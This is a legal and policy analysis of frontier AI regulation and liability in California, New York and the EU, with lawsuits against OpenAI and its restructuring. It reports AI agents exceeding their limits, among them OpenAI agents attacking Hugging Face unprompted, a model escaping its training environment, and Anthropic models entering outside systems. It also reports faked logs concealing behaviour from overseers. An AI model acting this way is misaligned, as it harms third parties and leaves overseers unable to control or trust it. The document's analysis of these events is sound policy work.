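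The hardest part to prove is that the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought an attack that caused limited financial damage and no injuries was too far removed from the mass harm the law describes. The state could answer that about 700 agents joined an attack on another company without being told to, and that the law lists evading a developer's control as one route to catastrophe. Both arguments are reasonable. That is a problem for a reporting rule, because the state may need a report before it can tell how dangerous an incident was.

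California's officials took the narrower view. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR had not yet published its findings about the faked logs by then. The hearing's background paper, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarised reportable incidents as those causing death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omitted deception, the only category that might have applied.

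The gap affects far more than one attack. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by November but told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK. If the others hurt nobody and involved no serious deception, OpenAI could lawfully have kept them from the state until investigators asked. Even when a company must report an incident, it need only give the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

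State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener is probably right, because a model acting on its own without a user's request was one of the bill's triggers. But the bill also required the incident to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument.

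OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants SB 53 to be stricter. On 21 August it asked California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the first major AI company to request changes to the law.

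OpenAI's definition would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face. It could miss the escape of 20 September, when a model left its training environment and queried a public chatbot, because nothing suggests that the model took confidential information from anyone. A rule based on loss of control would cover both events, and might give the state a warning before a model attacked somebody.

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and how to require independent verification of safety frameworks. The recommendations were due on 16 November, and he had raised the possibility of a special legislative session, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

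SB 53 may still apply to the July attack because California alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If any of those policies were part of its published framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty for breaking them, even though OpenAI had no duty to report the result.

### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The duty to follow a framework faced an early test in February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had released it without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding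 what it can do.

OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model lacked this ability, based on tests and the judgment of its internal safety advisers. But it admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

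Critics disputed both parts of the answer. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. No official finding has become public, so this remains an allegation.

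A court would have to decide what the framework required and whether the model had long-range autonomy. SB 53's good-faith exception applies to statements, not to a failure to follow the framework. So if the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI would have violated the law even if it had honestly misread the framework, though its good faith might reduce the penalty.

The ambiguity could help OpenAI more. Judges are often reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule. In a contract dispute, a court may interpret unclear wording against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 does not direct courts to treat frameworks this way. A developer could therefore benefit from its own unclear drafting, which gives it little reason to be precise.

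OpenAI explained its interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days if that explanation materially changed the framework, but not if it only clarified the existing rule. Either way, OpenAI would have done better to settle the rule's meaning before the release, when outsiders could have objected.

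The accusation was possible because OpenAI had published its framework and its risk rating. Breaches inside a company are harder to find. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the attorney general to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and his own suspicions. SB 53 protects some employees who report violations. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local. No penalty under the law has become public.

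### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. That version closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The negotiations considerably weakened New York's RAISE Act. The original version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is a direct safety requirement rather than a duty to follow a plan. The amended law dropped that ban. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

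New York requires faster reporting, giving developers 72 hours after they determine that an incident occurred, according to the New York Law Journal (2025), which called the financial stakes "modest". But Arnold and Llerena found that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would therefore raise the same doubts in New York, and the shorter deadline would make no difference if the attack did not meet the definition.

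*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes New York's most promising addition, a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office could require more detailed reports without another vote in the legislature, but it can't change the statute's definitions. Illinois has taken a different approach, adding outside audits to its version.

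### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further, because a company can break it even while following its own plan. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

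A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they are meeting these duties. OpenAI signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

Signatories write a framework that sets out which risks they will accept, and agree to proceed with a model only if its risks meet those criteria. This is close to a conditional promise to pause. They must also give the AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces the rules, an unredacted copy of the framework and any update within five business days. Companies choose their own criteria, but the Commission can decide that those criteria don't satisfy the law.

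The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal. If a company offers safety measures during talks with the Commission, the Commission can make the offer legally binding, which is the most direct way under these laws to turn a voluntary promise into a duty.

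The EU's maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's reported turnover of $70 billion is an annual rate based on recent sales. On that figure, the maximum would be $2.1 billion, which is about 11 days' revenue and 2,100 times the most California can seek for a single violation of SB 53. But the EU bases its fines on turnover in the previous financial year, when OpenAI was much smaller, so a fine in 2026 could not come close to $2.1 billion.

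| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

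The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack. The attack on Hugging Face fits this description much better than it fits California's definition.

The EU has less power over a model before its release. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development on a model that has not yet reached the market. The code also covers earlier stages of development, but a company could argue that the rules do not apply to an experimental model it never intends to sell. One of the models in the July attack was public, and the other was unreleased. The Commission can keep a model out of Europe, but it would find it much harder to make an American company stop training one in Texas.

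The Commission does not seem to have announced any fines under these rules by early December. A fine within four months would be quick, since the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. Models on the European market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

### Rewriting the plan before it binds

SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, without approval or advance notice, and the new version can be weaker. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that expects its next model to cross a threshold that would delay the release can lawfully raise the threshold first.

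A developer can also choose which promises to put in the document that the law covers. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in response to SB 53 and the EU's code, and said the framework would continue to evolve, according to CIO Dive. Anthropic also has a compliance framework for SB 53 and treats its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A pause promise that appears only in a voluntary policy may create no duty under SB 53, even if the company advertises it prominently.

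A company can't excuse an earlier breach by rewriting its framework. If it releases a model without a required safeguard on Monday, deleting the requirement on Friday doesn't fix the violation. The law is less clear if the company changes the rule internally, releases the model and publishes the change three weeks later. The company could argue that it had 30 days to publish. The attorney general could reply that the company had to follow the version the public could read. That seems the better interpretation, because secret changes would otherwise defeat the purpose of publishing the framework.

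The company's stated reasons must also be truthful. If internal messages showed that it had relaxed a rule to match a rival's launch, but it had publicly cited only new safety research, the attorney general could argue that the justification was misleading. An honest explanation that a competitor was catching up would be legal.

Publicity is the other restraint. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute has warned that many frontier developers are quietly walking back their safety commitments. SB 53 makes it harder to do so quietly, at least for commitments in the statutory framework. It is doubtful that embarrassment is enough, given that Anthropic dropped its pause pledge openly and explained why.

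Companies have a good argument against rigid plans. Safety testing is changing quickly, and a rule written in 2023 may address the wrong danger or require a safeguard that no longer works. After July, OpenAI needed to change within days how it isolated its models, and could not wait months for official review. A company that could never relax a rule would also have a strong reason to promise as little as possible. Since the law lets developers decide what their plans contain, a complete ban on changes would be hardest on those that had promised the most.

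This argument is a reason not to freeze frameworks, but it doesn't justify treating every change alike. A company should be able to tighten a rule immediately after an accident. There is much less reason to let it loosen a rule overnight when a model is about to trigger that rule. A law could require advance notice only for changes that loosen rules, but SB 53 applies the same 30-day rule to both kinds.

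### Federal bills and attempts to override state law

Congress could replace all the state laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws have so far failed. After the Senate removed the proposed ten-year ban on such laws in July 2025, supporters tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed this in November (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left it out. President Trump then signed his executive order against state AI regulation. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a few days later, according to the National Law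 Review.

The July attack revived interest in a federal safety law. By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give frontier developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to minimise catastrophic risks and submit to federal assessments, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*. The same week, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and dropped its opposition to four California bills. Newsom signed two of them, creating a state framework for independent AI audits.

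A duty of care would close the main gap in SB 53, because a company couldn't remove it by editing its own framework. A court or regulator would ask whether the company had been careful enough, whatever it had promised. But developers would not know exactly what the law required until someone applied it to them.

AI Central is suspicious of the companies' support, arguing that large developers can afford the lawyers and auditors such a law would require, while smaller rivals may not be able to. It adds that the proposals don't directly address how OpenAI isolated its models, which is where the July test went wrong. These are good reasons to examine the details of a bill, but a rule that benefits a company can also make the public safer.

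None of these proposals had become federal law as of the latest reports, and the politics are difficult. Trump called the industry's appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning. That would come much closer to giving government power over training than anything in the state laws.

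How a federal law pre-empts state law may matter as much as the duties it imposes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposes using SB 53 as the national standard, quotes Newsom as saying that it "does a little, not enough". If Congress copied SB 53 and barred the states from going further, its narrow definition of an incident would apply nationwide. California could then no longer fix the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, even though OpenAI itself has asked the state to do so.

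## Liability for harm caused by AI systems

A person harmed by an AI system can sue its developer for damages, and may win, even if the company broke no promise or safety statute. Such suits do not enforce promises, since a developer that secretly restarts a paused training run owes nobody damages if no harm follows. But claimants can offer a company's public commitments as evidence of what reasonable care required.

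### What a claimant has to prove

Most of these claims include negligence, which has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty means that the company had to take care to protect people like the claimant. Everyone generally has a duty not to injure others through carelessness, but not a duty to stop a stranger from committing a crime. One exception comes from *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. In 1991, a Florida appeals court refused to adopt this rule. Victims of two shootings now argue that a chatbot company had a similar duty.

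Breach means that the company was less careful than a reasonable developer would have been. Because the technology is so new, there is little settled practice to compare a company's conduct with, which makes its own rules valuable evidence. American courts often let a jury see such rules, but they don't usually treat breaking one as automatic proof of negligence, partly because that would penalise companies for setting high standards. For example, if OpenAI's agents damaged a hospital's records while a serious alert went unanswered for three hours, the hospital could cite OpenAI's own 30-minute limit for explaining such alerts as evidence of what the company thought reasonable.

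Claimants have begun to cite OpenAI's published standards against the company. Elbadil's *رجل يقاضي OpenAI ويتهم ChatGPT بمساعدة زوجته على تدبير تسميمه* reports that a man is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him and that its answers violated the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. He doesn't have to show that he read the Model Spec or that it was a contract.

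A promise to a particular person may create a new legal duty. Someone who undertakes to protect another person must use reasonable care if that person relies on the undertaking, or if the attempt leaves them in greater danger. A woman suing as Jane Doe says she told OpenAI that her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to stalk her. The company allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling", promised "appropriate action" and then did nothing, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026). If she put off protecting herself because of that reply, she has a much better claim than anyone who relied on Altman's statement about pacing.

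To prove causation, a claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the two are connected closely enough for the law to hold the company responsible. A claim can succeed even though nobody can fully explain why a model produced a particular answer. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), law professor Anat Lior says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data. Her example helps claimants most when the system itself does the damage. When a person acts on a chatbot's answer, the developer can argue that the person would have done the same thing without it.

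The claimant must also have suffered damage that the law recognises, such as an injury, a death or harm to property. Courts are more reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, and fear of what a future model might do is not enough.

### Is a chatbot a product?

In a product liability claim, the claimant has to show that a product's design or warnings were defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. This differs less from negligence than it seems to, because many courts judge a design by asking whether a safer one was feasible. But claimants can focus on how a chatbot behaved, without having to find out which employee made a mistake.

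Courts have been unwilling to apply product liability rules to ideas. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the information in the book was not a product.

The leading ruling on chatbots came in a suicide case. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a startup whose users talk to fictional characters, and Google in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. He felt he had fallen in love with one of the chatbots, and Garcia alleged that the company neither alerted her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let all but one of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product,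 as Dinçer (2025), in *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, reported. (Dinçer's organisation helped bring the case.)

The judge limited her ruling to defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. No appeals court reviewed either point, because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others in early 2026. Other judges can follow her reasoning but don't have to.

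Congress could settle the question nationally. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected that the new liability rules would set back American AI and the economy. More lawsuits would cost developers money, but developers already face these claims, and each judge now has to decide which rules apply.

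### The suicide cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions and helped him design a noose. According to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI replied that Adam's "misuse" of the chatbot had caused or contributed to his death, and that its terms of service prohibited users from asking for advice about suicide. The company also cited evidence that he first had suicidal thoughts at 11 and had asked people around him for help.

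The terms of service are a weak defense, because manufacturers usually have to guard against misuse they can foresee, and OpenAI's ban shows that it foresaw this misuse. The evidence about Adam's history is more important because a jury could use it to decide how much of the harm ChatGPT caused, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT was safe.

California's state courts have grouped together more than a dozen suits against OpenAI. A related federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. In April 2026 the judge let his estate's lawsuit continue alongside one brought for his mother's estate, Legal Newsline reported in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling concerned the overlap between the lawsuits and did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

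Tech Justice Law (2026), the group that employs Dinçer, announced three more cases in October. In one, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, want the court to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until someone has independently verified its safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Such an order would be close to a conditional pause, but for only one group of users. To get it, the family would have to win the case and then persuade a judge that damages were not enough.

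### The Florida State University shooting

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of them, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. She alleges that the accused man, who has pleaded not guilty, exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT, and that it told him how to operate weapons and when the campus would be busiest (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). Her claims include gross negligence, product liability and failure to warn. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, sued OpenAI in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

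OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage anything illegal. It has asked the court to dismiss the suits on several grounds:

- It could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).
- ChatGPT is not a product, and a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, as Field (2026) reported in October.
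- The First Amendment protects it, which Joshi disputes (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 25 November that the claimants had amended their complaints and that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the new versions too. As of the latest reports, the court had not ruled.

OpenAI's argument about factual information is strong if the case is about individual answers, since a library book could also explain how a gun works. Joshi's better argument is about the conversation as a whole, because a book can't notice a pattern in its reader's questions. According to EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026), her complaint says the messages together would have led "any thinking human" to see an imminent plan, and that ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" or was never designed to. But she would still have to prove that a warning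 or refusal would have prevented the attack. The accused man allegedly got his guns from his stepmother, and he might have gone ahead without ChatGPT.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The Tumbler Ridge claimants have stronger evidence that OpenAI knew of a danger, because the company had reviewed and banned the shooter's account eight months before the shooting. Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and 30 students, teachers and other witnesses followed on 2 September, bringing the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's lawsuit is separate.

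The claimants allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders overruled it. In the September complaints, they add that the decision lay with the team that handles public relations, run by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision (*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). Internal messages supporting the claimants would help to prove breach and might justify punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant and deter similar conduct. Chiang reported in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026) that the claimants want those damages and all of OpenAI's documents on the decision.

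Causation is harder to establish here too. The shooter opened a second account after the ban, and OpenAI says it found that account only after the attack. The claimants must show that the police would probably have acted on a warning in June 2025, and that this would still have made a difference the following February.

OpenAI has asked the U.S. court to dismiss the lawsuits so that British Columbia's courts can hear them. It argues that the witnesses and records are there and that the case raises questions about local policing, schools and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). These are respectable reasons, but moving the cases would also save OpenAI a lot of money if it lost. Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at a little under C$500,000 in today's money, and British Columbia does not compensate families for grief over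 a relative's wrongful death. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed the September lawsuits on OpenAI, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The latest reports mention no ruling on where the cases belong.

### The European Union's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon give European claimants an easier route to compensation. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of personal data.

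The directive also helps claimants who cannot inspect how a model works. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that it is likely. A developer can be liable for defects it introduces through later updates.

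Only individuals can claim under the directive, though, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it. The directive does not cover purely financial losses or property that people use only for work. It also does not apply to an experimental model that has never reached the market.

### What Hugging Face could recover

The July break-in by OpenAI's agents raises a different problem, because no user asked them to attack Hugging Face. According to *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026), Anthropic's models similarly got into three organisations' systems, and a Meta model breached a company during cybersecurity testing.

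Hugging Face does not appear to have sued. If it did, it could try to recover the cost of investigating the attack and repairing its systems, and any revenue lost to an interruption. If 20 engineers spent a month on the investigation and repairs at $25,000 each, the company could recover $500,000 for their work. Based on its reported revenue, OpenAI takes in that amount about every four minutes.

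The most obvious basis for a claim is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. Intent would be difficult to show, because OpenAI meant its models to attack test targets, not another company. The essay *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that every offence in the Act that might apply requires intentional access to a computer, even those that punish reckless or accidental damage.

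In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) think a legal claim is plausible, arguing that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet could count as reckless. They cite *United States v Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across university and military computers. They also cite *Bowen v Porsche* (2021), in which a judge allowed a claim over a software update that had unintentionally damaged a car's system.

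Both cases support liability for unintended damage after deliberate access. Morris released his program to get into other people's computers, and Porsche chose to send its update. OpenAI apparently never meant to enter Hugging Face's computers, so the cases support a claim against it less than they first appear to. The Act also bars civil claims for the negligent design of software, which is how OpenAI would probably describe Hugging Face's complaint.

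Evidence of earlier warnings could change this. Courts can treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowing it, and Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) notes that disabled safeguards or ignored warnings could affect the analysis. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble. Staff who missed the signs would only have been careless, but any who saw agents attacking outsiders and let the test continue would be close to knowing participants.

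A court has already applied the CFAA to an AI agent in *Amazon v Perplexity*, a case about a browser that shopped on customers' behalf. Amazon won a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. But the access in that case was deliberate, since Perplexity had built its agent to use sites like Amazon's and Amazon had told Perplexity to stop.

British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* questions whether the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to release such a system negligently or recklessly.

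Negligence suits the facts better. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards and left one link to outside software, which the models used to escape. Lawfare observed that the company's account did not describe the failure as negligence or a badly configured sandbox. Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration", which sounds much more like an ordinary human mistake. A California law, AB 316, bars both companies from arguing in their defence that the model acted autonomously, but they could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

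The main obstacle to a negligence claim is that the harm may be purely financial. In 2019 California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income when the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Hugging Face would therefore have a stronger case if the agents altered its servers or data than if they only copied information, even if the investigation was very expensive.

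Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act to fill the gap in the CFAA. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The attorney general and the states could also sue to stop offences. Liability would depend on whether the developer took reasonable care rather than on intent. The objection is that "reasonable" is a vague standard for a crime that could send an executive to prison, especially while experts disagree about how to contain these models. Many of Hawley's Republican colleagues also worry about falling behind China.

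### Where liability runs out

Some harms are too large for any company to pay for. A $10 trillion catastrophe would cost more than 140 times OpenAI's reported annual revenue. If a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, one ten times worse would cost the company no more, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

Character.AI is a much smaller example of the same problem. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, and it listed assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each. The company hopes to use the process to resolve the private lawsuits and government investigations together. Bankruptcy normally halts private lawsuits against a company, and anyone whose claim succeeds may have to share what is left with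 its other creditors.

Compensation is also hard to win when the harm is spread over many people. If an agent costs each of a million people $20, nobody has a good reason to sue alone. A class action lets one person sue for the whole group, but judges often refuse to allow it when each member's injury needs separate proof. Some victims never find out what happened. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not detected the intrusion before the company reviewed its own records.

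Courts are also slow compared with AI development. Garcia's case took about 15 months to settle, even without a trial or an appeal. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, before a jury had heard any of the several suits against the company that involved the model.

### Strict liability

Strict liability would make a developer pay for certain kinds of harm even if it had been careful. Courts already apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, and Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that they should extend it to advanced AI. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes treating a model's actions as those of the company deploying it. Under this rule, if the law required intent, a court would ask whether the model had it, and OpenAI would be liable for its model's hacking of Hugging Face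 as though the company had done it.

Strict liability gives AI developers more reason to slow down than negligence law does. A developer that takes reasonable care is not liable in negligence for the accidents that still happen, no matter how many dangerous tests it runs. Strict liability makes it pay for those accidents, which gives it a reason to run fewer tests.

A serious objection to strict liability is that AI benefits many people who never pay the developer, so a company that bore all the costs but received only some of the benefits might hold back useful work. "Advanced AI" is also too broad a category for strict liability, since millions of people use it to write emails, which isn't dangerous in the way blasting is. Testing a model's hacking skills with its safeguards off is a much better candidate. Asking whether a model had intent is also difficult because researchers don't agree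 on what that would mean. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* warns that asking this would come close to making the agent a legal person.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, defends, with qualifications, applying ordinary negligence law to the development and release of these models. He calls negligence the common law's most general and flexible kind of claim. That flexibility is useful while the technology is changing, but it means juries must decide what care a developer should have taken, with very little experience to guide them.

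### Punitive damages for near misses

An AI catastrophe could cause more harm than any company could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should add punitive damages when a small accident reveals a risk of a much larger one. The company would then pay for the larger risk in instalments, before a catastrophe happened.

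Suppose that a certain kind of test has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected cost is $10 million per test. If one test in ten leads to a minor break-in, a court could make the company pay $100 million for each break-in, which averages $10 million per test. Damages calculated this way would make Hugging Face's $500,000 claim expensive enough to affect OpenAI's decisions.

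However, nobody knows the real probability, and if a jury's estimate were off by a factor of a thousand, its award would be too. Weil's proposal also conflicts with existing law. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, while he would award them without proof of malice or recklessness. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and $100 million would be 200 times Hugging Face's compensation. The Court has sometimes considered the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused, but in 2007 it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case.

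Weil's plan could also encourage secrecy. Anthropic found its three intrusions by searching its own records, and a company that expected to pay $100 million for each one might not look. Damages alone would increase this risk, but strong reporting duties and whistleblower protections would reduce it.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to buy insurance before they train or release a dangerous model. Victims could then be paid even if the company failed, and an insurer could require the company to isolate its tests better before covering it. American nuclear law is a precedent. Each reactor operator must buy $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident all operators must contribute to a shared fund, for a total of about $16 billion. In return, the law caps their liability.

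The limit leaves the largest losses with the public, and a similar limit for AI would weaken the incentive that liability is meant to create. Insurers also have little data to set prices with, and one flaw in a popular model could lead thousands of customers to claim at once. Ordinary policies may not help much either. After the July attack, the law firm Vorys advised companies to look for gaps in their cover for AI incidents. In California, insurance would also fit badly with Weil's proposal for punitive damages, because the state does not allow insurers to pay them.

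If an insurer underestimated the risk of a dangerous training run, the run would look cheap to the developer, and the insurer might discover its mistake only after a disaster. If every insurer refused cover, a law meant to put a price on the risk would instead stop the training altogether.

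## Boards, charters and the OpenAI restructuring agreements

Courts usually get involved after an AI system has caused harm. The people who can stop a training run when it goes wrong work for the developer or sit on its board. In most companies, managers make the daily decisions, directors can overrule them, and shareholders elect the directors. Outsiders normally cannot make any of them order a stop.

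OpenAI is an exception because it began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. In 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have sued to block the plan, but they agreed that October not to object after OpenAI made about 20 commitments, several of them about safety.

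### What OpenAI agreed to

The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business, OpenAI Group PBC. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the charity requires those directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most work, benefits all of humanity.

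This rule is narrower than it sounds, because a director could still oppose a pause by arguing that it would let a less careful rival take the lead. That argument concerns humanity's interests rather than profit, and Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pause pledge. A director who mainly cared about revenue could also use it, and an attorney general would struggle to prove that motive.

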